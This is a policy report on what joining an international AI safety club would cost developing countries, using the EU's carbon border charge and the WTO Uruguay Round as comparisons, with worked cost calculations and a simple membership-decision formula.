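# What joining an AI safety club would cost developing countries, and how membership could be made worth having

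## What an AI safety club is and what membership would require

An AI safety club is a group of states that apply common safety rules to advanced AI and reserve some benefit for members, such as access to their markets or to computer chips. A state gets this benefit only if it meets a comparable-regime condition, which requires its own regulation to be as strict and as well enforced as the club's.

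No club of this kind operates as of December 2026, but many developing countries would find it hard to join one because they have few officials who could test an AI model, and some have no AI law to enforce. A state's capacity gap is the difference between the laws, staff, tools and money that membership requires and those it has. A club could shut out countries with a large gap even if no one had found their AI dangerous, much as critics say the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the emissions embedded in certain imports, shuts out poor exporters. Evidence on how a club would treat such countries comes mostly from older regimes in trade, finance, aviation, nuclear power and ozone protection, none of which governs anything quite like AI.

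### Why states might want a club

The case for a club starts with harms that cross borders. A company can offer a model online to users almost everywhere on the day of its release. A model is a digital file, so a thief can copy it exactly and carry it on an ordinary storage drive. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, add that someone could release a biological or chemical agent far from the place where an AI system helped to design it. So even a country with excellent rules is exposed to harm from countries without them.

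Competition between governments could make matters worse. Safety work takes time and money, so a government may relax its rules to help its own firms compete or to attract foreign ones, and other governments may then do the same. Trager and colleagues fear this "race to the bottom", though they argue from incentives and give no example of a developer that has moved to escape safety rules.

Members would join for different reasons. States want AI to be safe, but those with leading AI industries also want to keep selling it abroad, while the others want better access to it. Firms under strict rules would like their foreign competitors to face the same rules. They also have reason to fear a bad accident anywhere, since it could turn investors and the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power.

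### Nordhaus's climate club

Shared interests may not be enough to hold such a group together. Each state benefits when the others show restraint, whether or not it does the same, so each has a reason to leave the restraint to others. Economists call this free-riding, and climate policy is the standard example. *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) argues that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris accord relied on voluntary arrangements, which encourage free-riding.

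The economist William Nordhaus proposed a club with a penalty for staying out. In the version set out in *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015), members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Each member can reach that price through a tax, tradable permits or a mixture. To make joining cheaper than not joining, members put a uniform percentage tariff on imports from non-members. Unlike the EU's charge, the tariff does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods.

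*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested the idea in an economic model. Without sanctions on outsiders, the only stable coalitions were ones whose members barely cut emissions, but small trade penalties could sustain a large coalition that made deep cuts. *Climate Club*, a contest entry by Peterson that summarises the modelling second-hand, puts the necessary duty at 4% for carbon prices of up to $50 a ton.

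That is a strong result about whether a coalition holds, but a coalition can hold while some of its members are worse off than before it formed. The analogy with AI is also loose. A carbon price is a single number, which a finance ministry can set and a foreign government can check. AI safety has no such number, so members would have to judge a country's laws, inspectors and testing methods. Every country emits carbon, but very few train the most capable AI models, so a penalty on outsiders would fall largely on states that contribute little to the danger. Nordhaus's tariff also lets trade continue at a slightly higher price, while the main AI proposal relies on bans.

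### The International AI Organization

That proposal comes from Trager and colleagues, twelve researchers including two at Microsoft. They would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) for civilian AI and leave military and intelligence systems to other agreements. It would focus mainly on frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose models whose capabilities could endanger public safety.

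The first step is a set of common standards for data centres, AI firms and the governments that regulate them. The IAIO would write these with national regulators and industry. The standards would set a minimum, which countries could meet through their own legal means while still disagreeing about issues such as privacy. In one version, each state would license large training projects, the firms behind them and large data centres.

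The IAIO would then certify states. This is called jurisdictional certification because it approves a country's whole system of regulation rather than a firm or a product. Assessors would check separately that a state had put the standards into law and that it could reliably enforce them. Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The FAA assesses the country rather than the individual airline, so a careful airline can lose access because its government has too few inspectors.

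In forestry, auditors for the Forest Stewardship Council certify companies and their projects rather than countries, so a good company in a badly governed country can still reach the market. Under the IAIO design, which certifies countries, a software firm in Nairobi with a safe product would be shut out if Kenya lacked a certificate.

Members would enforce the certificate through their own trade laws, since the IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone. They would import only AI products whose supply chains run entirely through certified states. Trager and colleagues leave unsettled how much trade this would block. Their main description covers the whole supply chain, so members would reject a product that a firm in an uncertified state had built on an American model. Their list of what states would have to do is narrower, and requires only that any AI used in developing a product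 be trained in a certified state. Under that rule, members would admit the same product. For countries that use AI but do not train it, most of the damage from an import ban depends on which wording the founders choose. Either version would be hard to enforce, because customs controls were developed for physical goods and software does not pass through a port.

Members could refuse to export specialised chips, AI models and finished AI products to uncertified states. They could also adopt a "no undercut" policy, like those of the groups of states that control exports of missile parts or chemical equipment, to stop a buyer refused by one member from finding a willing seller in another. But Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, since governments that control chip exports already weigh other factors. A country could therefore meet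 all the club's requirements and still not get the chips.

The IAIO could also make enforcement a condition of certification. After some lead time, a state would have to write the import and export limits into its own law to get or keep its certificate. Ordinarily, punishing a state that breaks an agreement takes political will, and each government would prefer that another did it. Under this rule, punishment would happen by default, and states would have to organise to prevent it. Trager and colleagues cite work by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance did better.

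The option's proposers admit that a stricter agreement is harder to launch and that the exit of one large market could set off a chain of departures. Small states that joined would also have to restrict their own AI trade with uncertified neighbours, which might be their natural customers. Each country that joined would make it harder for those still outside to trade in AI.

Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to become a global body, and they treat clubs of aligned states as an alternative. A club would be quicker to set up and its members would trust each other with more secrets, but other states would see its standards as less legitimate and comply with them less. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could begin and let their trade policies push others to join. A global body that started this way could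 for years look like a club to governments outside it.

Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably be legal under World Trade Organization rules, as long as they follow agreed international standards and actually reduce risk.

They also say that developing states could take part at low cost, especially if the IAIO offered delegated monitoring, in which it would run technical checks on firms at the request of the state with authority over them. They give no figure for that cost.

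### When a state would join, and when it would gain

A government deciding whether to join has to compare how well off the state would be inside the club and outside it. It has to measure both against the same pre-club baseline, which is how well off the state was before the club and its penalties existed. The comparison then depends on four quantities.

- G is the gain from membership, such as chips or models that the state could not get before.
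- S is the support it receives, in money, training or equipment.
- C is the accession cost, meaning everything the state and its firms must spend or give up to join and to remain members.
- P is the loss that the club imposes on outsiders.

A member ends up at G + S − C relative to the baseline, and an outsider at −P. So a state joins if

G + S − C ≥ −P

and it is at least as well off as before the club only if

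G + S − C ≥ 0.

The two conditions are the same when P is zero. As P grows they diverge, and a state can rationally join an arrangement that makes it poorer. To use invented numbers, a country that would gain 2, receive support worth 1 and pay 5 would be 2 worse off as a member. If staying out would leave it 4 worse off, it would still join, so its signature would not show that it was satisfied with membership.

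If a country's hospitals already use a foreign AI model, keeping that model adds nothing to G, because the country had it before the club. Losing the model counts toward P. A club's founders could describe continued access as a generous benefit of membership when they have only promised not to take it away.

Founders who want a reluctant state to join can raise the support they offer (S) or the penalty for staying out (P), and either may get it to sign. Support costs the founders money and leaves the new member better off. A penalty may cost them little, particularly against a small economy, but it leaves the new member with the same unattractive terms. P is smaller if a state can get models or chips elsewhere, perhaps through China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

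The rule leaves out two things. The first is the benefit to a state if the club makes AI safer for the whole world. The state would enjoy that benefit whether or not it joined, so it cannot affect the decision, although a full account of the state's welfare should include it. The second, which is more serious for poor countries, is the risk that a state tries to join and fails. A government with a large capacity gap might spend heavily on new laws and staff, fail certification, and end up worse off than if it had not applied, because it would bear the wasted expense as well as the outsider's loss.

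### Developers, hosts and deployers

The four quantities differ greatly between countries, depending mainly on what each country does with AI. A frontier developer state has companies that train the most capable models. A compute host has large data centres for training or running AI, whoever owns or rents them. A deployer state mainly uses models that others have built and run elsewhere. A country can fill more than one role, and its roles can change.

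Few states are developers. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant machine learning systems from 2022 in which the United States had 16, the United Kingdom 8, China 3, and no other country more than 2. The count is old, and "significant" is a looser test than "frontier". Development tends to be concentrated because training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it. Many more countries can therefore use such models than can make them, and most developing countries are deployer states.

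A chip ban would hurt a compute host most, because its data centres need new hardware. To join, it would also have to supervise large facilities that may belong to foreign companies. A deployer state has few such facilities to supervise, but it stands to lose access to foreign models and, under the broad version of the import ban, foreign customers for whatever its firms build with them. Developer states would probably write the rules, and they already have regulators or could afford to set them up.

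### What exists in December 2026

Existing arrangements are voluntary. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, France's presidency published a more detailed text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promise to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings of serious incidents. They also accept that responsibility should depend on an actor's role in AI.

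States and companies can join the Paris Call by endorsing it, without an inspection. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and the accompanying note describes the text as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine states and nine companies. The added states are Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States or China. Sierra Leone is one of the least developed countries (LDCs), the UN's official list of the poorest and most vulnerable states, and it could sign because nobody had to certify its regulator first. But signatories commit themselves to safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so a country needs such authorities or must be able to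 rely on someone else's.

The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A state that declines to sign loses no trade, so P in the participation rule is zero.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is even further from being a club, because its parties other than the US administration are companies. Six firms accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The administration was considering whether to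 give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would bind companies under American law but would not create a common certificate for states or a trade penalty for those without one.

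## How a border condition can exclude states without regulators: the EU's carbon charge

Unlike the AI agreements of 2026, the EU's carbon charge puts a condition on trade. The charge, called CBAM, has applied since 1 January 2026 to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. EU producers of these goods already pay for their emissions through the EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS). Without a similar charge on imports, production and its emissions might move to countries with weaker climate rules, a shift economists call carbon leakage.

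Exporters can keep selling to the EU without their government joining anything or passing any law. But a factory in a country with weak institutions can face a carbon charge several times higher than an identical factory elsewhere, because the charge depends heavily on records that some countries have difficulty producing.

### One shipment of aluminium

Suppose a smelter in a poor country ships 100 tonnes of unwrought aluminium to the EU in August 2026. To pay the carbon charge, the importer must buy one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide that the rules count against the shipment. It will probably try to recover some of the cost by paying the smelter less. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and the first declaration, covering all 2026 imports, is due by 30 September 2027, according to AlCircle's *EU CBAM after H1 2026*.

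The bill follows from this formula:

charge = certificate price × (embedded emissions − free-allocation adjustment) − carbon price already paid at home

Embedded emissions are those released in making the goods. For aluminium, CBAM so far counts only direct emissions, which come from fuel and chemical reactions at the smelter, and excludes those from generating the smelter's electricity. The smelter's operator can measure the direct emissions and hire an accredited verifier to check the figures. Suppose the verified figure is 1.6 tonnes of emissions per tonne of metal, or 160 tonnes for the shipment.

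The free-allocation adjustment gives importers a discount to match the free emission allowances that EU producers still receive. The discount equals a benchmark for the product multiplied by a "CBAM factor", which OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* puts at 97.5% for 2026 and 90% for 2028. It disappears in 2034, when the free allowances end. Each commodity code has its own benchmark. This example uses an invented one of 1.4 tonnes and ignores a further correction factor, which stood at 100% in 2021–2025. With the 2026 CBAM factor, the discount is 136.5 tonnes, and the importer needs certificates for the remaining 23.5.

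The Commission sets the certificate price from the average auction price of EU allowances. The price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*) and €82.32 for the third (Crane, 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*). At the third-quarter price, the importer pays €1,935.

If the smelter has no verified figures, the importer must use a default value, which depends on the product and the country it comes from. For unwrought aluminium from India the default is 1.87 tonnes, according to Greensutra, an Indian vendor, and the smelter's country might have the same one. A 10% mark-up raises it to 2.057 tonnes, so the shipment counts as 205.7 tonnes of emissions. After the discount, the importer needs 69.2 certificates and pays €5,697, nearly three times as much as with verified figures for the same metal and the same emissions.

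The table repeats the calculation for later years, with the same certificate price and the same invented emissions and benchmark.

| Year of import | CBAM factor | Default mark-up | Charge with verified data | Charge with default value | Extra cost of having no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 10% | €1,935 | €5,697 | €3,762 |
| 2028 | 90% | 30% | €2,799 | €9,640 | €6,841 |
| 2034 | 0% | 30% | €13,171 | €20,012 | €6,841 |

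The EU is phasing in its penalty for missing data faster than its carbon price. The penalty reaches its full level in 2028, when the smelter with verified data will still be paying only about a fifth of its eventual charge. If the EU used different benchmarks for verified and default emissions, as its rules allow, that would change the exact amounts but not the schedule.

### Where weak institutions raise the bill

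The EU has a good reason to set the default high, because otherwise the dirtiest producers would gain by reporting nothing. But the same mark-up applies to a smelter that hides its emissions and to one that cannot find anyone qualified to check them.

Qualified verifiers were scarce in Europe too. AlCircle expected the first ones to be accredited around September 2026, about eight months after the charge began, and the Commission did not publish its guidance for them until 24 August. Smelters can still get their 2026 figures checked before the declaration is due in 2027. But a plant that had no meters in January 2026 may be unable to work out what it emitted that month.

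Verification also favours large producers. In the example, verified data saves about €38 on each tonne of aluminium. If a verifier charged €20,000, including travel (another invented figure), the smelter would have to ship about 530 tonnes a year to recover the fee. A large smelter would hardly notice that fee, but a small foundry might reasonably choose to pay the default charge. The fee is higher in a country with no verifiers of its own, because they have to travel further.

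Factory operators outside the EU also have a lot to read. The European Commission's *CBAM legislation and guidance* lists thirteen implementing acts and a series of guides for these operators, dated 14 August 2026. The Commission promises versions in eleven more languages, including French, Arabic and Portuguese, "soon". Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique, one of the countries with the most reason to read them.

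Some defaults were also wrong. Officials accidentally left values for certain ferro-alloys from Zambia and Zimbabwe and for hydrogen from Gabon and Liberia out of the tables, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's own explanation. The figure for "other countries and territories", which was equal or higher, applied instead. The Commission corrected the tables in July 2026 with retroactive effect, before anyone had bought a certificate, so the mistake probably cost little. Still, it shows how much exporters without their own data depend on the Commission's tables. The Commission has to revise the defaults and mark-ups by December 2027.

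The last part of the formula, the deduction for a carbon price paid at home, depends on the exporter's government. The rules described in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) require the payment to come from a mandatory scheme that covers both exports and goods sold at home. Recognised schemes include those of China, India, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Only the amount paid after free allowances and refunds counts, and an independent certifier must confirm it.

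If the smelter's government had collected €1,000 in emissions tax on this shipment, the importer could deduct about 12 certificates. The total cost would be the same, but €1,000 would go to that government instead of to Europe. Without such a tax, the importer has nothing to deduct. Missing measurements also hurt the importer's deduction, because an importer that relies on default emissions may deduct only a default carbon price set by the Commission, whatever the smelter paid.

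A firm cannot make up for its government's inaction with voluntary spending. DevelopmentAid's *The EU's carbon border adjustment* gives the example of a producer that receives all its allowances free and spends €200,000 on voluntary carbon credits. None of that money would reduce the EU's charge, while €20,000 spent on compulsory allowances could.

The EU wanted the deduction to encourage carbon pricing in other countries, and Moreschi and Medinilla's *CBAM turns inward* credits it with doing so in countries including Türkiye, Brazil and China. These are large economies with substantial administrations. A state that cannot run a carbon tax has the same incentive to adopt one but is much less able to do so.

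### Mozambique's smelter

Low-income countries supply little of what the EU imports, but the goods the charge covers may matter a great deal to their own economies. CER's *Learning from CBAM's transitional phase* (2024) makes this point with Mozambique and Zimbabwe as examples. In Mozambique, an LDC, the exposure came largely from one factory, the Mozal aluminium smelter near Maputo.

*Implications of EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism for Mozal* (Wolfram and Pereboom, 2025) compares Mozal's production costs with those of other smelters, using data on 153 that were producing in 2023. It ranks the smelters from cheapest to most expensive, varying the electricity price for Mozal and the carbon price for all smelters. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the price its supplier wanted, Mozal was at the 69th percentile without a carbon price and at the 26th with a price of $75 per ton of carbon dioxide,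 which made it one of the cheaper producers. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the same carbon price moved it from the 39th percentile to the 15th.

The best-known example of an exposed exporter might gain from CBAM, because it emits less carbon per ton of metal than most of its competitors. We therefore shouldn't assume that the whole charge is a loss to poor countries.

The study probably overstates the gain, though. It applies the carbon price to every smelter, while CBAM charges only for what a smelter sells to the EU, so a rival that sells to China pays nothing. The study also counts emissions from electricity, which helps Mozal because its supplier runs a hydroelectric dam, but CBAM's current rules for aluminium give no credit for clean power. Wolfram and Pereboom call the scenario an upper bound on long-run carbon costs and expect Mozal's real position in 2026 to be closer to the one without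 CBAM.

They also estimate that a Mozambican carbon tax of $75 per ton would raise about $87 million a year from Mozal's 2023 emissions, or 2% of the government's tax receipts. Mozambican consumers would pay hardly any of it, because almost all the aluminium is exported. If Mozambique had no such tax and CBAM reached its full extent, the EU could collect the part of that sum that came from sales to Europe. To collect the tax itself, the government would need to write a tax law, measure one smelter's emissions and satisfy a certifier. This would be a modest task for a rich country, and it might be manageable for Mozambique too, with only one large plant to measure.

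The question is hypothetical for now, because South32, the Australian company that owns most of Mozal, stopped production there in March 2026 after failing to agree a new power contract (McKay, 2026, *South32 waiting for IDC to play hand in Mozal sale*). *South32 Recorded Costs of 117 Million Dollars As Result of Mozal Shutdown* (allAfrica, 2026) attributes the shutdown to the dispute over electricity prices, which had nothing to do with carbon. Earlier forecasts of CBAM's effect on Mozambique assume a trade that has since stopped.

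### The critics' case and the EU's replies

Critics' first objection to CBAM is that the EU applied its own carbon price to other countries' goods without their agreement, which some call regulatory imperialism. India and South Africa have complained repeatedly, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, according to IEEP's *The EU CBAM's reform and remaining implementation challenges* (2025). CBAM is also one of several European rules that exporters now have to meet, including rules on deforestation and on companies' supply chains, and an exporter may have only one compliance officer to handle them all.

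EU member states sell the certificates, so a poor exporter's payments go to Europe unless its own government taxes the emissions first. Moreschi and Medinilla note that the Commission has proposed a Temporary Decarbonisation Fund, which they see as part of a wider push to protect European industry.

The EU can answer that the charge is still small. If aluminium sells for €2,500 a tonne, the charge on the shipment above is less than 1% of the metal's value with verified data, and the default charge is a little over 2%. But the charge will grow, and by 2034 the default charge on the same shipment would be about 8%.

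Another reply is that small importers are exempt. Companies that bring in no more than 50 tonnes a year of iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement combined owe nothing, and AlCircle puts their number at about 182,000. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 establishing a carbon border adjustment mechanism* applies the limit to each importer, not each exporter. A large Chinese mill selling 10 tonnes to a small German workshop may therefore benefit when a small Zambian foundry selling the same amount to a large German trader does not. The threshold also leaves more than 99% of the originally covered emissions subject to the charge, so it cannot do much for countries that export metal in bulk.

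The third reply is technical help, and here the Commission has at least produced guides and explanations for trading partners. These tell a factory what it has to measure, but they don't pay for the meters or the verifier, which account for much of the difference between the two bills.

Some critics want to delay payments until 2028. That would help exporters that used the time to set up measurement, but any that didn't would start paying just as the mark-up reached 30%.

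### Exempting the poorest countries

CBAM has no exemption for LDCs. Adding one would be economically simple, because LDCs supply so little of what the EU imports that the EU would lose little revenue and few emissions would escape the charge. The main practical risk is that producers elsewhere would route their goods through an exempt country, but customs officers already have to watch for this with ordinary tariffs.

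Exempting LDCs from CBAM could conflict with WTO rules, which normally require members to treat every member's goods as well as they treat any other country's. An exception, the Enabling Clause, lets rich countries offer lower tariffs to poor ones, and the EU uses it to admit almost everything from LDCs duty-free. But the EU presents CBAM as the counterpart of the carbon price its own producers pay, not as a customs duty, so it is unclear whether the Enabling Clause would cover an exemption.

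An exemption would also make it harder for the EU to defend the charge on environmental grounds. WTO rules allow some trade restrictions that protect the environment, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. A tonne of carbon dioxide does equal harm wherever a factory emits it, so a complainant could ask why a smelter in India pays the full charge when one in Mozambique is exempt. The EU could reply that a very poor country is not in the same situation, and it might win. WTO members could also agree to a waiver. But the EU would be taking a legal risk for countries that have little influence in Brussels.

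A less drastic option is to drop only the mark-up for LDCs, which would cut the default bill in the example by €1,539, or 27%. Another is to pay for measurement and verification, which would cut the bill by €3,762, or about two-thirds, and the EU would then know what the smelter emitted. This second option would also raise fewer legal problems, since every country's goods would stay under the same rules.

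The EU has instead moved to strengthen CBAM. Its governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 1 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The deal would add 417 products with a high steel or aluminium content from 2028 and raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports. The Council and the Parliament still have to adopt it formally. In a poor country that hoped to export finished parts instead of raw metal, more firms would then need emissions records.

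The deal creates a process for temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Harm to the exporting country is not a ground for exemption. Moreschi and Medinilla had warned in October that the reform would also explicitly limit exemptions through trade agreements, and they described non-EU countries' priorities as "an afterthought".

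### Testing a product and testing a state

Despite its faults, CBAM lets a careful firm document its own emissions when its government is weak. The smelter can install meters, hire a foreign verifier and send the results to its customer even if its country's environment ministry has no staff. It loses the deduction for a carbon price paid at home, but low emissions can still reduce the charge.

An AI safety club could exclude more than CBAM does by closing that route and certifying only whole states, as in the proposal for an International AI Organization. It could also impose a greater loss on those it excludes. Under CBAM, the smelter without data keeps its market and pays an extra €3,762, or about 1.5%, on a shipment worth perhaps €250,000, while an AI firm in an uncertified state would lose all its sales to members.

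One reason to choose the harsher design is that some of the dangers do not come from the product on sale. Testing a medical chatbot can show whether it gives bad advice, but not whether the company that made it is also training a more dangerous model, or whether a thief could copy that model from the company's servers. Finding that out requires legal power over the company, which normally only its own government has. Unlike aluminium, an AI product can also change after it is tested, since a developer can update software in minutes.

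These reasons apply strongly to a country where companies train advanced models, but much less to a firm that adapts a certified American model for clinics in its own country. Testing that firm's product would reveal most of what could go wrong. A club could let such firms submit their products directly to a recognised tester. The club would then need certificates only from states where dangerous training or storage takes place.

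Even under CBAM, a product's treatment depends partly on the country it comes from. Goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, all rich countries, are exempt because those countries take part in the ETS or have linked their own systems to it. This is close to a comparable-regime condition. The default values also treat every unmeasured factory in a country alike.

Firms could also lose their separate treatment because of other firms' conduct. If the Commission catches one producer evading CBAM, every producer in the same country could lose the right to use its own emissions data, according to Dan Maleski of the consultancy Redshaw Advisors, quoted by Argus Media. Moreschi and Medinilla likewise warned that the reform's country-level risk criteria could limit the use of real data. A smelter that followed the rules would then pay a charge based on default values because another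 producer broke them. This risk exists even though inspectors know how to measure carbon emissions. Members of an AI safety club would have more reason to distrust a firm's own evidence and would be more tempted to judge the firm by its country.

CBAM's default values also have no obvious equivalent in AI. The EU can let in a shipment with missing emissions data because it can assume high emissions and charge for the extra tonnes. Nobody knows how much to charge for an AI model that hasn't been tested for the ability to help design a virus. A club that lacked evidence about a product could restrict how customers used it or demand more tests, but a frightened government would find it easier to ban the product.

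Exempting an LDC with one smelter from the EU's carbon charge would leave only that smelter's emissions uncharged. But if a club exempted an LDC from all AI rules, a developer could move there to avoid them, and a single model could do harm far beyond the country's share of trade. Limiting the exemption to firms that use other companies' models would avoid most of that danger.

An import ban might hurt poor countries less than the example of CBAM suggests. CBAM hurts because some of them already sell Europe a great deal of metal. Few sell AI products abroad, so a ban on those products would at first do them little harm, though it would hurt the software firms they hope to have later. But a club could also cut off the chips and models they buy, whereas CBAM restricts only what they can sell to the EU.

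## What joining would cost and which countries could not pay it

A country would have to join the club to keep buying members' chips and models, and some countries could not afford to join. No state has yet paid the cost of joining such a club for AI, so anyone estimating it has to split it into parts and look for the price of each.

| Part of the cost | When it falls due | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
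| Drafting law | Mostly once | Very little |
| Staffing a regulator | Every year | The number of AI firms, above a minimum team |
| Testing models | Every year | The number of models and local adaptations, above a minimum team |
| Inspecting data centres | Every year | The number and size of data centres |
| Securing sensitive information | Once for equipment, then yearly upkeep | Very little |
| Compliance by local firms | Once to adapt, then every year | The number of AI firms |
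| Attending standards meetings | Every year | Very little |
| Giving up policy freedom | As long as membership lasts | Trade with non-members, and how badly the club's rules fit local needs |

Information security is on the list because a regulator would have to know things that thieves would want, such as how a developer's model could help someone make a weapon. Its inspectors would therefore need secure computers and vetted colleagues, even in a country with only a handful of AI firms.

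Attending standards meetings is cheap by comparison, but a country that stays away has no say in rules it must later follow. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, but none was African (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final.

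Joining would reduce a country's policy freedom, a loss that does not appear in any budget. A member could no longer attract AI firms by offering them lighter rules, and it might have to stop buying cheap models from a country without a certificate.

### What governments spend on testing

Testing is the easiest part to price, because several governments have published budgets for their AI safety institutes. The UK's science ministry, DSIT, gave its AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029–30. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report.

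Other institutes have much smaller budgets. The American one started with $10 million in total, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024). Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* puts Australia's funding at A$29.9 million, or about US$20 million. The think tank CSIS estimated in October 2024 that most institutes had around $10 million a year, according to the personal website veda.ng.

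Figures for developing countries are scarcer and less reliable. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* includes India and Brazil in a second wave of countries setting up institutes, but does not give their budgets. An unsigned online list, *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, puts the budget of India's institute at ₹20 crore, a little over $2 million, without specifying the period. The institute works through existing technical universities, which may be why it costs so little. According to the same list, Kenya joined the international network of institutes without having a formal institute of its own.

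A small deployer state would not need to copy the British institute. If British testers find that a model can help design a virus, their finding holds in Fiji too. Fiji's regulator would mainly have to check how local hospitals and banks use models that others have tested. It would still need a few people who can understand a test report and notice when a local firm has removed a model's safeguards.

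Even a small team is expensive for a small country, because the minimum cost of a team hardly depends on population. An institute costing $10 million a year would cost less than one US cent per person in India, about $11 in Fiji and about $1,000 in Tuvalu. But the gain from membership mostly grows with the economy, since a larger country has more hospitals and firms that can use a better model. So even if two countries faced the same terms and needed the same basic law, joining could be clearly worthwhile for one and a waste of money for the other.

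Funding might not be enough. A government that can pay five engineers still has to persuade them to stay when foreign companies offer several times the salary. If two leave, it may no longer be able to do the work the club certified it to do.

### The Uruguay Round bill

The best historical comparison for the total cost of joining is the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. Earlier trade deals mostly cut tariffs, which a government can do with a signature. The Uruguay Round also required members to rewrite domestic rules and build agencies to enforce them, as an AI safety club would.

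In *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments* (1999), Finger and Schuler used World Bank projects to estimate the cost of implementing the commitments and concluded that an entire year's development budget was at stake in many LDCs. Complying with just three agreements, on customs valuation, intellectual property, and food, animal and plant health, would cost a country about $150 million, according to Finger's *The WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries* (2000). This was more than the annual development budget of eight of the twelve LDCs for which Finger and Schuler could find a figure.

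The $150 million is useful as an order of magnitude, but it is a rougher estimate than its later use might suggest. Finger lists sixteen elements of customs reform that can each cost more than $2.5 million, or at least $40 million in total. Mexico spent over $30 million on intellectual property, and Argentina spent over $80 million on plant and animal health. These amounts add up to $150 million, so the figure seems to combine one example from each field, two of them from fairly large middle-income economies. Finger warns that LDCs might pay more because they start further behind. They might also pay less, since few of them export as much food as Argentina. The comparison with development budgets covers only a quarter of the 48 countries that were LDCs at the time.

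Finger cared about the return on the money as much as the amount. He thought the reforms might be worth paying for in perhaps 20 developing and formerly communist countries. In the other 80 or 90, he thought they would be a bad investment, and that basic education, particularly for girls, would bring a much higher return. These countries had signed anyway, because the WTO offered its agreements as a single package and governments did not want to be left out. By January 2000, 80 or 90 countries were in breach of the agreements.

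Some of the required spending also failed to address more basic needs. The customs agreement covered how officials value imports, but some border posts had no electricity or telephones. An AI safety club could make a similar mistake by requiring a poor country to set up a laboratory for frontier models when its health ministry cannot check the diagnostic software it buys.

The agreements also took away choices that rich countries had enjoyed. France introduced patents on medicines only in 1960, Japan in 1976 and Switzerland in 1977, all after they had industrialised. Finger and Schuler summed up the rich countries' message as "Do it my way!" A developing country could in principle design its own intellectual property rules, but it would have had to pay to develop them and then to defend them at the WTO.

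AI safety would probably need less construction than the Uruguay Round did, because many countries can use one good test of a model, whereas every meat exporter needs its own clean slaughterhouses. But a slaughterhouse lasts for decades and a test of an AI model can be out of date within months, so a larger share of the cost would recur every year. The WTO had little power to make governments carry out their promises, and most of the countries in breach kept their membership and market access. An AI safety club that strictly enforced certification would take both away from countries that fell behind.

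### Who has laws, regulators and testers

Few countries already have what a club would require. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, scored 40 countries on measures including their laws, institutions, research and international engagement. Seventeen had a law or an official framework related to AI safety, and nine of those had both. Most of the laws were about cybersecurity or information security. Nine countries and the EU had an AI safety institution. One was Argentina, whose government had announced its unit as a tool against cybercrime. Counting this unit probably helped Argentina rank 13th, just above Italy and India.

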